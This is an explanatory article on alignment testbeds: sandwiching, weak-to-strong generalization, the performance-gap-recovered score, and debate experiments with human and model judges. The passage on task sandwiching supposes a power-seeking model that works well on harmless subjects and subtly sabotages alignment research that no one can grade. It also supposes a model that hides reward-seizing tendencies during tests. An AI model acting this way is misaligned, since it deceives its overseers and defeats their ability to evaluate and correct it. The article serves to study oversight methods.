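# Ground rules for alignment testbeds: what methods may use, and whether the rules match real deployment

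## Alignment testbeds and what their rules are for

An alignment testbed is an experiment for comparing methods of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. It has a task, one or more models, a score and a set of rules. The experimenters know the correct answers to the task, called the *ground truth*, but they withhold them from the method being tested and use them only for grading. This imitates a situation AI developers expect to face, in which they must train and rely on systems whose work no person can check.

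Training today relies on people who can check a model's work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, people rate the model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good from bad. In the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Raters could not reliably say whether the code follows the user's wishes or is safe to run, and nobody knows how a model trained on simpler work that people could judge would behave on such code. More generally, supervised learning relies heavily on the labeler being more capable than the model that learns from the labels, as Ansh points out in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

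Developers need methods that work when nobody can check the answers, but such methods are hard to evaluate because nobody can tell whether they produced good answers. Researchers therefore test them on tasks with known answers and act as if nobody knew them. How much the result is worth depends on how well the test imitates the real situation. A method that makes some use of the hidden answers will score too high, and a good method may look useless if the rules forbid something that real developers will have in abundance.

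### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed practising alignment on models that were already better than some people at some task. Her leading example was health advice from OpenAI's large language model GPT-3. Its training data included a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so it could plausibly have given better advice than strangers on Reddit. But by default it continued the prompt as a random internet user might. Getting the better advice out of it, with help only from people who have less medical knowledge than the model, is a small version of the problem developers will face later.

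Some superhuman systems are not useful for this practice. AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human, but the win or loss at the end of each game is enough to train it. Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks, such as advice or summarisation, where nobody can write the training signal as a formula.

The proposal that researchers adopted was *sandwiching*, in which the model is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. In Cotra's coding example, researchers first train a model to write short functions, using demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers. They then try to match that performance with a process that people who cannot code could carry out. Other versions use physicists and people who know very little physics, or fluent bilinguals and people who have one language and a dictionary. The less able group is allowed plenty of help. Other models can explain technical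 terms or fetch and summarise papers for them, and the researchers can split a hard question among many people.

The exercise is worth doing because neither the experts nor their data may be used in training, a rule Cotra later agreed the proposal should have stressed more. The expert-trained model is used only for comparison. Cotra also asked that the procedure not depend on the researchers' own understanding of the domain in ways that wouldn't carry over elsewhere. This requirement is easy to overlook, because a physicist designing a scheme for supervising physics answers can build a good deal of physics knowledge into it without labeling a single example.

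A follow-up to Cotra's proposal asked what such a project needs before it can teach anyone much, and came up with four requirements:

- a trustworthy score, based on experts or some other source of ground truth;
- a model that can do better at the task than the people labeling its training data;
- room for improvement, meaning that simple baselines fall short, and fall short because the training objective is wrong and not merely because the model is incapable;
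- a natural plan of attack, as simple as the problem allows.

The room for improvement can take a weaker or a stronger form. In the weaker form, a bigger model would also score better, but a better objective would greatly raise the score of a model of fixed size. In the stronger form, models stay well below the best possible score however large they are. The follow-up preferred the stronger form because it probably resembles the future more closely.

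It then graded an example of its own against the list. The task is to answer questions about a document long enough to nearly fill the model's input. The model reads the whole document, while each labeler sees only a snippet of about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The example got five out of five for scoring, since people who read the entire document can tell whether an answer is right. It got three for the model, which is superhuman only because the labelers see so little of the document. Suitable questions are also hard to find. If a single snippet settles the question, supervision is too easy, and if the answer requires combining many passages, the model may fail as well. The example got two for room for improvement, because training a model on documents short enough for the labelers to read in full might work about as well as any cleverer method.

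The plan of attack uses three models. One would learn to judge whether a snippet supports an answer, a second would search the document for the snippet most likely to persuade that judge, and a third would pick the answer with the best support. The rules about who sees the full document matter here, because a snippet can mislead out of context, and only people with the full document can catch the error. A labeler who sees only the snippet can't.

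### Why the grader must know more than the supervisor

The sharpest objection in the replies to Cotra describes a more serious form of that weakness. It concerns projects that train a model on human feedback and then count it a success because people like the results. Training has selected for outputs that look good to people, so their approval confirms only that the outputs look good. A design for a fusion power plant could pass such a test despite a serious danger that none of the judges knew to ask about. The commenter called such projects useless at best, and added that they would probably produce the most impressive demonstrations, since an output optimised to please raters will please investors too.

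Sandwiching answers the objection by separating the people who supervise the model from the source of truth used to grade it. If non-coders approve a function that fails on some inputs, the expert engineers can see it fail, and the score falls. The commenter accepted this and thought sandwiching was the most promising part of the proposal, but gave an 80 percent chance that nobody would find a solution that works across domains without major conceptual progress. The commenter's reason was that a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve, working with a lawyer who knows the law, usually ends up with a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law, and people have been trying to close that gap for centuries. Cotra thought the problem could be anywhere from fairly easy to very hard, given how little effort anyone had put into the AI version.

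The separation protects only against errors that the grader can see. If the expert engineers and the non-coders share a blind spot, the testbed will miss the errors it causes. For some tasks, it is also unclear that one group knows better. Another commenter raised the case of moral questions. When crowd workers and appointed moral experts disagree about abortion, neither group is necessarily mistaken, so turning the crowd workers' judgments into the experts' would not show that a method can find the truth. Sandwiching therefore suits tasks where "more able" has a plain meaning, such as when one person has read the whole document and the other has read only a paragraph.

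### The weak-to-strong setup and its score

Experiments with people are slow, and for many tasks it is hard to assemble the right combination of model, novices and experts. Burns and colleagues replaced the novices with a weaker model, and they compare this setup to sandwiching. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a small model on ground truth. This is the *weak supervisor*. It then labels a fresh set of examples, with whatever mistakes it makes.
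2. Fine-tune a large model on those imperfect labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its score is the *strong ceiling*.

The experimenters then grade all the models against the true answers. If the large model from the second step scores higher than its supervisor, the result is called *weak-to-strong generalization*. It can happen because the large model may already represent the task well from its earlier training on text, in which case the weak labels need only indicate which task the experimenters want.

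*Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* allows only one model in the method to train on true labels: the weak model, because it stands in for a human who understands part of the task. The ceiling model is outside the method and serves only for comparison. The next section discusses how well a small model stands in for a person. People use the name "weak-to-strong generalization" for both this experimental setup and the training techniques that do well in it, which has caused some confusion. *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* argues that the first use better fits the motivation behind the work, which is to model the oversight problem so that people can develop methods.

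To compare methods, Burns and colleagues defined the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Each term is a score on the same test. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. With a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, plain fine-tuning of GPT-4 on language tasks typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 percent. Results were much poorer on reward modeling, the task of predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, and no method worked consistently in every setting. The research group EleutherAI later ran the setup on two open models, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B, and found the basic effect on 21 language datasets. Most of its attempts to improve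 on plain fine-tuning failed. Only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of helping consistently, so the basic effect seems better established than any ranking of the methods for increasing it.

A method's PGR depends partly on how the ceiling model is trained. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60, a method scores 75 and the ceiling is 80. The method has recovered 15 of 20 points, a PGR of 0.75. If someone then trains the ceiling model with more true labels or a better recipe and it reaches 90, the same method, still scoring 75, has recovered 15 of 30 points, and its PGR drops to 0.5.

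Burns and colleagues intend the ceiling to correspond to "everything the strong model knows". The follow-on essay *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* similarly describes the goal as drawing out the large model's capabilities as if one could train it on ground truth. A fine-tuning run only estimates that ceiling. A poorly tuned run sets the ceiling too low and inflates PGR. If the ceiling is only two points above the supervisor, one point of noise in the method's score moves its PGR by 0.5.

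On a single task, if two methods are measured against the same supervisor score and ceiling, the choice of ceiling cannot change which one ranks higher, because PGR rises with the raw score. It can change the ranking when PGR is averaged over several tasks. For example, suppose the supervisor scores 60 on both task A and task B, the ceiling on task B is 80, and only the ceiling on task A varies.

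| | Score on A | Score on B | Mean PGR if A's ceiling is 80 | Mean PGR if A's ceiling is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 75 | 65 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Method Y | 66 | 72 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Raising the ceiling on task A changed which method won, because method X's lead came from task A and each point on that task now counts for less. A rule about how to train the ceiling therefore affects how much each task counts, though few readers of a results table would realize this.

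If a method adds a stage of training, the ceiling model must also get that stage. In the reward modeling experiments, the best method of Burns and colleagues added a stage that needed no preference labels, and they gave it to the ceiling model too. Otherwise, the ceiling would not have shown what true labels could add to a model that had already had the same extra training, and part of the apparent recovery would have come from the extra training alone.

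### How much of deployment a testbed should copy

Researchers agree on withholding the ground truth from the method being tested, but they differ on how much else the rules should restrict. On the permissive view, which *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* states most plainly, experimenters hold out the ground truth for a domain "and otherwise go no-holds-barred" in pursuit of the best performance. They may limit some resources, for instance by supplying only non-expert labelers, but they don't restrict how the method uses what is available. This lets very different approaches compete on equal terms, such as using AI assistants to help people judge answers, changing how a model learns from bad labels, or combining the two. It also means that nobody has to guess in advance which methods to forbid.

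*Protocol evaluations* has a more demanding aim, which is to test whether a developer's exact plan for training, checking and deploying a model would work in the real case. Ordinary sandwiching is flawed for this purpose because it uses weak supervisors and expert graders, while the real case has expert supervisors and no grader, and success depends on whether the outcome is in fact good. Success in the test predicts success in the real case only if the gap between the supervisors' ability and the task's difficulty is comparable in both, and nobody knows how weak the test supervisors should be to achieve this.

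The essay proposes changing the subject instead of weakening people. Suppose a developer hopes to use a powerful model for alignment research, a field where even the best humans know little. The developer would keep string theory out of the model's training data, then run the intended training process with string theory in place of alignment research. The supervisors would know about as much string theory as the best alignment researchers know about alignment. The developer could then check the model's work against existing physics. The test would use the same model the developer means to use for alignment research, and its supervisors would understand the subject as poorly as they will in practice.

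This is a far closer match than a GPT-2-level model teaching GPT-4, but it is much harder to arrange, because someone has to decide to leave a science out before the model's initial training begins. The match is still incomplete, because a test is shorter than a deployment and can miss rare, catastrophic failures, and because a model working against its developers could deliberately behave well during the test. Both essays leave that last possibility for separate treatment. *Protocol evaluations* also concedes that its complaint about weak supervisors matters less for now, because the gap between today's models and dangerous future ones is larger than any difference the choice of supervisor makes.

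The permissive view seems the better guide for finding promising methods, and the demanding view for deciding whether to trust one. But the permissive view also depends on assumptions about deployment. Withholding the correct answers imitates the lack of reliable answers in deployment, and supplying only non-experts imitates a deployment constraint too. Under the permissive view, a testbed copies only those few features of deployment. Whether that is enough depends on how a method uses the freedom it is given.

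### When a rule is too loose or too tight

A rule is too loose if it allows help that developers won't have in deployment, and too strict if it bans help that they will have.

In the coding sandwich, letting the non-coders consult test cases that expert engineers wrote for the same functions would be too loose, because the tests would reintroduce the experts' knowledge. Forbidding them to run the code would be too strict, because developers will surely be able to run a program in a sealed environment and see what it does. Banning all correct labels would also be too strict in many settings. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes training a model to answer difficult questions truthfully by starting from other questions that humans can answer, and there is no reason to expect such questions to run out.

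A single rule can be both too strict and too loose. The 200-token limit on labelers is too strict as a model of future overseers, who will be able to read as much of a document as they have time for and ask an AI system to summarize the rest. The limit may also be too loose, because a labeler can judge almost perfectly whether a short, plain passage supports an answer, whereas the overseer of a superhuman scientist might misjudge every individual step.

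An overly tight rule wastes research effort and may rule out a method that would have worked. An overly loose rule can give a bad method a good score and lead to its deployment, where by assumption nobody will have the answers that would expose it. This risk is a reason to be strict about anything that resembles access to the truth, including the indirect access experimenters gain when they tune a method against the hidden answers. It is a weaker reason to be strict about everything else.

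The test does not suit every rule, because some rules are not meant as forecasts. A testbed will usually fix the large model, because if two teams use different ones, a difference in their scores may reflect the models and not the methods. Similarly, Cotra's proposal did not count making the model larger as aligning it. This rule separates gains in raw ability from gains due to better supervision. It would be far too strict as a forecast, since developers regularly enlarge their models. Giving the ceiling model the same extra training as the method serves a similar purpose.

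Testbed rules that exist to make methods comparable should be judged by whether they treat all methods alike, not by whether they resemble deployment. Confusing them with rules meant to mirror deployment can lead developers to reject a useful method. If a testbed caps the number of weak labels so that all methods can be compared cheaply, a method that does poorly with few labels and very well with many will lose. That result counts against using the method in deployment only if developers will also be short of weak labels.

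## How the supervisor is made weaker than the model

The supervisor in a testbed has to be worse at the task than the model, or there is nothing to test. Researchers weaken the supervisor in four main ways, each imitating a different limitation of future human overseers.

| Handicap | Future limitation it imitates | What the supervisor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | The model knows facts and methods that its overseers don't | Read everything the model writes and think it over |
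| People short of time | The model reads or produces more than anyone can check | Understand any part they choose to look at |
| Judges who cannot see the source text | The model has seen evidence that its overseers have not | Reason as well as ever about what they are shown |
| A smaller model | The model is better at most things, reasoning included | Carry out the task, with more mistakes |

A person overseeing a superhuman system would probably face several of these limitations at once. Testbeds usually impose only one, so a method that compensates for it can look better than it is. For example, page references greatly help a supervisor who is short of time, but they would be little use if that supervisor also couldn't understand the page.

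### People without knowledge or time

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) put Cotra's then untested sandwiching proposal into practice at the AI company Anthropic, using the first two handicaps. It studied lack of expertise with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which come largely from practice exams for school, university and the professions. It studied lack of time with QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. A story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes.

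A data-labeling company recruited ten people, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter AI assistant, then a different 100 alone and without web search. The figures below are percentages of correct answers; guessing would score 25%.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Assistant alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Assistant alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
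| People with the assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the assistant, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both tasks, people working with the assistant scored higher than either did alone, and about ten points higher than the assistant at its best. On QuALITY, participants asked the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the story for it. On MMLU, where they had no text to search, they first asked for facts and definitions, then put each answer option to the assistant as a separate true-or-false question. They also restarted the conversation to see whether the assistant would contradict itself, on average twice per question, compared with 0.1 times on QuALITY.

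Checking for contradictions is weaker than checking for a quotation, because an assistant that is consistently wrong will pass. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims. Even when the weighted vote reached maximum confidence, the answer was right only 81 percent of the time on MMLU and 88 percent on QuALITY. Success under a time limit is therefore decent evidence that a method helps people find what they can verify, but much weaker evidence that it helps when they can verify nothing.

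Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question so that participants could learn which strategies worked. The researchers acknowledge that deployment has no equivalent. The feedback seems to have taught participants little, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 percent between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But it spared them the hardest part of the overseer's job, deciding without feedback that a strategy is reliable enough to trust.

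The experimenters also dropped one participant from each group for scoring well above the assistant when working alone. One scored 84 percent on MMLU and the other 89 percent on QuALITY. Sandwiching requires this exclusion because the supervisor must be weaker than the model. The exclusion also makes the assistant look more useful, because the remaining participants are the ones it was most likely to help.

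### Restricted models in place of people

An experiment like this can take weeks to set up, and each question can take a person tens of minutes. Samuel Bowman, who led the study, suggested in 2022 that researchers could run some of these experiments in hours by replacing the non-experts with a deliberately weakened language model, an approach called *artificial sandwiching*. A small model might judge a debate between two larger ones, or a model limited to short texts might question one given a long document. Researchers can also use more tasks this way, because a task that is easy for people is still suitable if it is hard for some model.

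Bowman meant this as a way to pilot techniques before trying them on people, but said it could not replace the human version because it gives researchers no practice in working with real participants or in handling the particular ways a model's behavior departs from what people want.

If the two models had similar training and differ only in ability, their goals may not differ meaningfully. The weaker model's best strategy is then to hand over the task and accept whatever the stronger model returns. Such a testbed would reward blind trust, which is not what developers want to learn from it.

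Experimenters therefore have to add a conflict. Debate adds one by assigning one debater the wrong answer. A reply to Bowman proposed a chess version in which a weak player may consult a strong program that sometimes recommends a losing move whose flaw only a strong player would notice. Another reply argued that debates over multiple-choice questions miss the interesting part of sandwiching, which is drawing out what a person wants and getting that information into the model.

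The weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues avoid the problem of blind trust because the weak model only labels examples, without input from the strong one. The result then depends heavily on the kinds of mistakes in the labels.

### Mistakes that are easy to copy

A model trained on a supervisor's labels can learn the task, or it can learn to predict the labels, including the mistakes. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, because people wrote so much of their training text. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of a small language model. If human mistakes are easier for a model to copy than a small model's mistakes, then experiments that use small models as supervisors will overstate how well weak supervision works.

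Burns and colleagues measured copying by counting how often the strong student model gave the same answer as its supervisor. If the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 70. A student that agrees on 80 must share at least ten of the supervisor's mistakes. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some mistakes. The added training term that encourages confident predictions reduced agreement, mostly because the students copied fewer mistakes.

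Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Larger models may understand the task better and so keep to the right answer, in which case the advantage should carry over to human labels. Or a small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to predict, in which case the advantage may disappear when a person does the labeling.

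The team tested how much this matters by varying the type of mistake while holding the supervisor's accuracy fixed. In one experiment they trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal features, and let the supervisor use only some of the features available to the student. The student could then reproduce the supervisor's judgments exactly, and improved on them very little. When the team instead flipped correct labels at random to reach the same error rate, the student was far more accurate than its labels, because the mistakes had no pattern to learn.

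In the most extreme version, they added to every question a sentence stating the supervisor's answer, which made the answer trivial to copy. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) under plain fine-tuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, with an uncertainty of about 0.1 either way, so the two methods could no longer be told apart.

Human supervisors won't write their verdicts into the question, so the real case should be less extreme. But a model that can work out a person's verdict from the question alone is partway to the extreme case. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether their results hold when children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest models, which would test the substitution directly.

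### Mistakes that models share

Small models may also be poor substitutes because they resemble large models too closely. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the resemblance with a score that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction is needed because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would if their mistakes were unrelated, and a higher score means they share more mistakes.

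The team then ran the weak-to-strong procedure with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The student gained most on tasks where it had least resembled its supervisor beforehand, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflects differences in the accuracy gap between the two models. Holding that gap constant reduced the correlation to −0.35, which is still clear evidence of a link.

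A supervisor whose errors differ from the student's may help because it has knowledge the student lacks. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the weak supervisor got right and the strong model got wrong even after training on true answers. When trained on the weak supervisor's labels instead, the strong model answered 42 percent of these correctly. Some of that could be variation between training runs, but the supervisor probably passed on some knowledge too. If so, a student could exceed the "ceiling" in these experiments, which is the strong model's accuracy after training on true answers.

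People presumably differ from a large model more than a small model does, and they know things about their own wishes that no training text contains. Experiments that use a small model as the supervisor may therefore understate both what a human supervisor would contribute and how readily the student would copy human mistakes. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so it is unclear whether weak-to-strong results are too optimistic or too pessimistic overall.

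Different models often make the same mistakes, and this overlap seems to grow with ability. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Picking among the wrong answers at random would give 33 percent. More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them on different architectures. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend across 130 models. Replacing an old weak supervisor with a newer, better one may therefore also make the supervisor's mistakes more like the student's.

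Experimenters also can't count on a panel of models to give independent answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so the vote often selected that option.

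### When the judge cannot see the text

How the supervisor is weakened can change which method performs best. The clearest example comes from experiments on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, where a single adviser argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions, and with direct answering, where the judge gets no help.

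*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate, a single adviser and direct answering on nine sets of questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and adviser, and four models served as judges. In some tasks the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, and a program marked whether each passage they quoted appeared in it. In others, on mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, nobody had hidden information. Debate beat the single adviser in both kinds of text task, but its advantage over direct answering depended on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

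| Judge | Debate against direct answering, article hidden | Debate against direct answering, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the middle two judges the most informative when nothing is hidden, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped the middle two judges only slightly or not at all. Testing only with hidden articles would have made debate look like a clear success.

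A judge who works alone and cannot see the article has little information, so almost any reliable evidence will help. All four judges did best when they received the article. Earlier results on QuALITY, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, suggested that verified quotations alone helped judges more than quotations combined with arguments. The experiment may therefore have measured the value of the quotation checker more than the value of debate.

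Whether that makes the handicap unrealistic depends on the deployment. Kenton and colleagues expect the gap between people and superhuman systems to extend to reasoning, mathematics and creativity, where no program can certify that a step is sound. But overseers will also lack information. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. It adds that in earlier experiments with people, many of the judges' mistakes came from advisers obscuring relevant evidence. Someone supervising an AI agent that has read thousands of files is in this position, and a program can easily check whether a quoted line is in a file. The hidden-article test suits that case fairly well, but it is much less informative about judging a new scientific argument.

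The comparison between debate and a single adviser also depends on whether the adviser can choose its side. In the main experiments it had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which Kenton and colleagues concede makes it an easy baseline for debate to beat. When the adviser could choose, it chose correctly on 88 percent of the hidden-article questions, and judges were more accurate with the adviser than with a debate in which one debater also chose its side. But judges were much worse at noticing when the adviser was wrong than when the debater was. Debate is therefore safer if the strong model is often wrong or its mistakes are very serious, and the single adviser may score higher otherwise.

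### People and models judging the same debates

All four judges in those experiments were models, and they may have been worse at judging debates than people would be. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic questions on which their strongest judge had picked the wrong side. In 11, the judge itself had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. They also suspected that training had prepared the models more for answering questions than for weighing arguments, and recommended comparing them with human judges.

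*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares human judges with weaker AI models. Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. The judges were eight weaker models and 507 people, who were spread over five versions of the experiment. About half the people started with a false belief about the general topic, so the experimenters could test whether debate corrected it.

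Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that chance could easily explain. Results for model judges varied. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

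These figures don't quite show that people judge debates better than models do. Most of the models started with far higher accuracy, so they had less room to improve. Also, 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The human groups began ten points apart, so their final scores differ by less than the changes suggest.

To match the human starting point, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold true or false beliefs, which lowered their initial accuracy to around 50 percent. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly, the latter by ten points, but did not help Claude Sonnet 4. The accuracy of GPT-5.2 judges with false beliefs fell from 16.7 to 5.6 percent after the debate. A model that defends a belief it was told to hold may just be following instructions, which is different from how a person holds on to a prejudice.

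Even with these doubts, the choice of stand-in clearly affects whether a method looks promising. A team that used Claude Sonnet 4 in place of human judges would probably have dropped debate, while a team that used people, or Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructed beliefs, would have kept working on it. Models are still useful for cheap first trials, but failure with one model judge is a poor reason to abandon a method meant for people.

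### Keeping the supervisors and changing the subject

With all of these handicaps, experimenters have to guess how weak to make the supervisor, and in what way. The string theory test, known as *task sandwiching*, avoids this guess because people working at their full ability supervise string theory research as a stand-in for alignment research, and experimenters grade the work against existing physics.

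This setup fixes the size of the gap between supervisor and model, and because the supervisors are people, it also reproduces human mistakes. A model inclined to predict human verdicts can therefore do so in the test just as it would in deployment. One success would be weak evidence, so the proposal calls for tests in many comparable fields. A critic doubted that string theory is comparable, arguing that alignment research depends much more on first teaching the AI what a good suggestion is.

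A model with its own aims could defeat the test. Suppose it wants to gain power and would prefer that alignment research fail. It can do good work on string theory, because progress in physics doesn't threaten its plans, and that work makes the developers' procedure look reliable. When the developers then apply the procedure to alignment research, the model can do subtly poor work that nobody can grade. It could do this without recognizing the test as a test, by working well on harmless subjects and badly on threatening ones.

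A good result therefore indicates how useful the procedure is if the model is not scheming. It gives little information about whether the model is scheming or what would happen if it were. The test may also miss less calculated misbehavior. For example, a model that would seize control of its reward signal if it could may hold back during the test because it expects the security measures to stop it.

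### Doubts about learning from present models

Some researchers doubted from the beginning that experiments on current models could teach much about far more capable ones. In March 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal. Both were then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

Hubinger worried mainly that getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would waste a lot of effort on engineering specific to medicine, and would have preferred research aimed directly at getting models to say truthfully what they know. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a check that researchers had picked a hard enough problem, and that they should skip the work of turning the result into a product. Cotra also argued that a project framed as making GPT-3 honest would tend to correct errors people can already spot, whereas the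 interesting challenge is to get a model to add to what people can do. Hubinger found this a good point and became more favorable to the proposal, but still expected a lot of useless product engineering.

Yudkowsky had more fundamental doubts, because GPT-3 obviously contained medical knowledge but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it. He had more hope for studying the model's internals than for new ways of training it from outside. Cotra thought there was room for both, and had emphasized sandwiching because it is a concrete problem and progress on it is easy to recognize.

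Yudkowsky saw some value in sandwiching, as long as the system is too weak to fool the expert graders and researchers don't make too many attempts. He also listed reasons a success might not carry over to later systems. The model in the experiment might be unable to model human psychology in detail. Its training might have applied much less optimization than later training would. The test cases might resemble the training cases, whereas a very capable system would change the world it operates in.

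This stemmed from a disagreement about how machine learning generalizes. Yudkowsky held that trained systems generally don't learn the underlying concept a person would learn from the same examples. Cotra replied that many alignment researchers disagree and see plenty of human-like generalization in neural networks, but did not find their arguments especially compelling either and remained uncertain.

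The later experiments support at least the first of Yudkowsky's conditions. When Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's answers trivial to predict, nearly all of the weak-to-strong improvement disappeared. A model that understands people well enough could also predict a human supervisor's answers. Yudkowsky had asked researchers to state which conditions in their experiments might be necessary for the result. Burns and colleagues did so, and the first difference they list is the ease of imitating human supervisors.

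## Which labels a method may use

A testbed that withholds the ground truth must still specify which other labels a method may learn from. Most testbeds follow one of four rules, each based on a guess about what human overseers will be able to do.

| Rule | What it assumes about future overseers |
|---|---|
| Weak labels on every case | They can give an opinion on anything, but will often be wrong |
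| Reliable labels on easy cases only | They judge some cases correctly and know which ones those are |
| A fixed labeling budget | They can judge hard cases correctly, at a price |
| No labels | Their judgments would add nothing, or would mislead |

More than one of these assumptions can hold for the same developer. A company overseeing an AI programmer might have quick opinions from ordinary staff on every change, reliable judgments on short functions, and a security expert's verdicts on a few dozen larger programs. A testbed that allows only one of these sources can't measure the benefit of a method that combines them.

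### Weak labels, plus true labels from another task

The weak-to-strong experiments use weak labels on every case, and their strict version uses nothing else. Real developers will also have plenty of correct labels for other tasks.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) uses such labels. Its large model, Qwen-14B, learns to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, smoothed toward the labels of similar questions.

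Training this predictor requires true labels, because someone has to mark the model's past answers right or wrong. Lang and colleagues took these labels from ARC, a set of American grade-school science questions, rather than from the test tasks. The full method outperformed every competing method on all three test tasks, but the competing methods did not use ARC labels. The most informative comparison is therefore with a version that trained the predictor on ARC but did not use it to choose labels.

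| Share of the performance gap recovered (%) | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on weak labels | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Smoothing only, no ARC labels | 63.1 | 30.6 | 21.1 |
| Predictor trained on ARC but not used | 64.4 | 33.1 | 29.7 |
| Full method | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

On SciQ, which like ARC consists of science questions, training on the ARC labels alone achieved about three quarters of the full method's gain over plain fine-tuning. On CosmosQA, a reading task, it achieved about a third. Choosing labels selectively seems to help, but much less than the headline comparison suggests. Using ARC is a reasonable way to forecast deployment, since developers will certainly have answers to grade-school science questions. A fair comparison would also give the ARC labels to the rival methods and the ceiling model.

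The predictor, used to decide when to trust the model, also transferred badly to harder material. Lang and colleagues measured how often it ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where guessing would score 50 percent. Trained on ARC, it scored 89 percent on SciQ but 48 percent on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Training on GSM8K raised the score on those problems to 69 percent.

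### How far easy labels carry

This is one case of a wider problem, which is whether training on cases that people can label helps with cases they can't. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied it by giving models only easy examples and testing them on hard ones. Depending on the dataset, they compared third- to fifth-grade science with eighth-grade science, high-school questions with college questions, or math problems of two or three steps with problems of six to eleven. Their score was

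supervision gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

The formula compares accuracy on the hard questions after training on easy examples, after training on hard examples, and with no examples. It resembles the performance gap recovered, but its baseline is the large model without training examples rather than a trained small model, because the large model may already do much better.

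Easy examples usually recovered between 70 and 100 percent of the gap in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues think this is because the models already had the necessary skills and the examples only brought them out. They also found that easy labels can be the better choice, because hard labels cost more and contain more errors. On some specialized physics questions, people who have or are studying for a PhD are wrong as much as 40 percent of the time.

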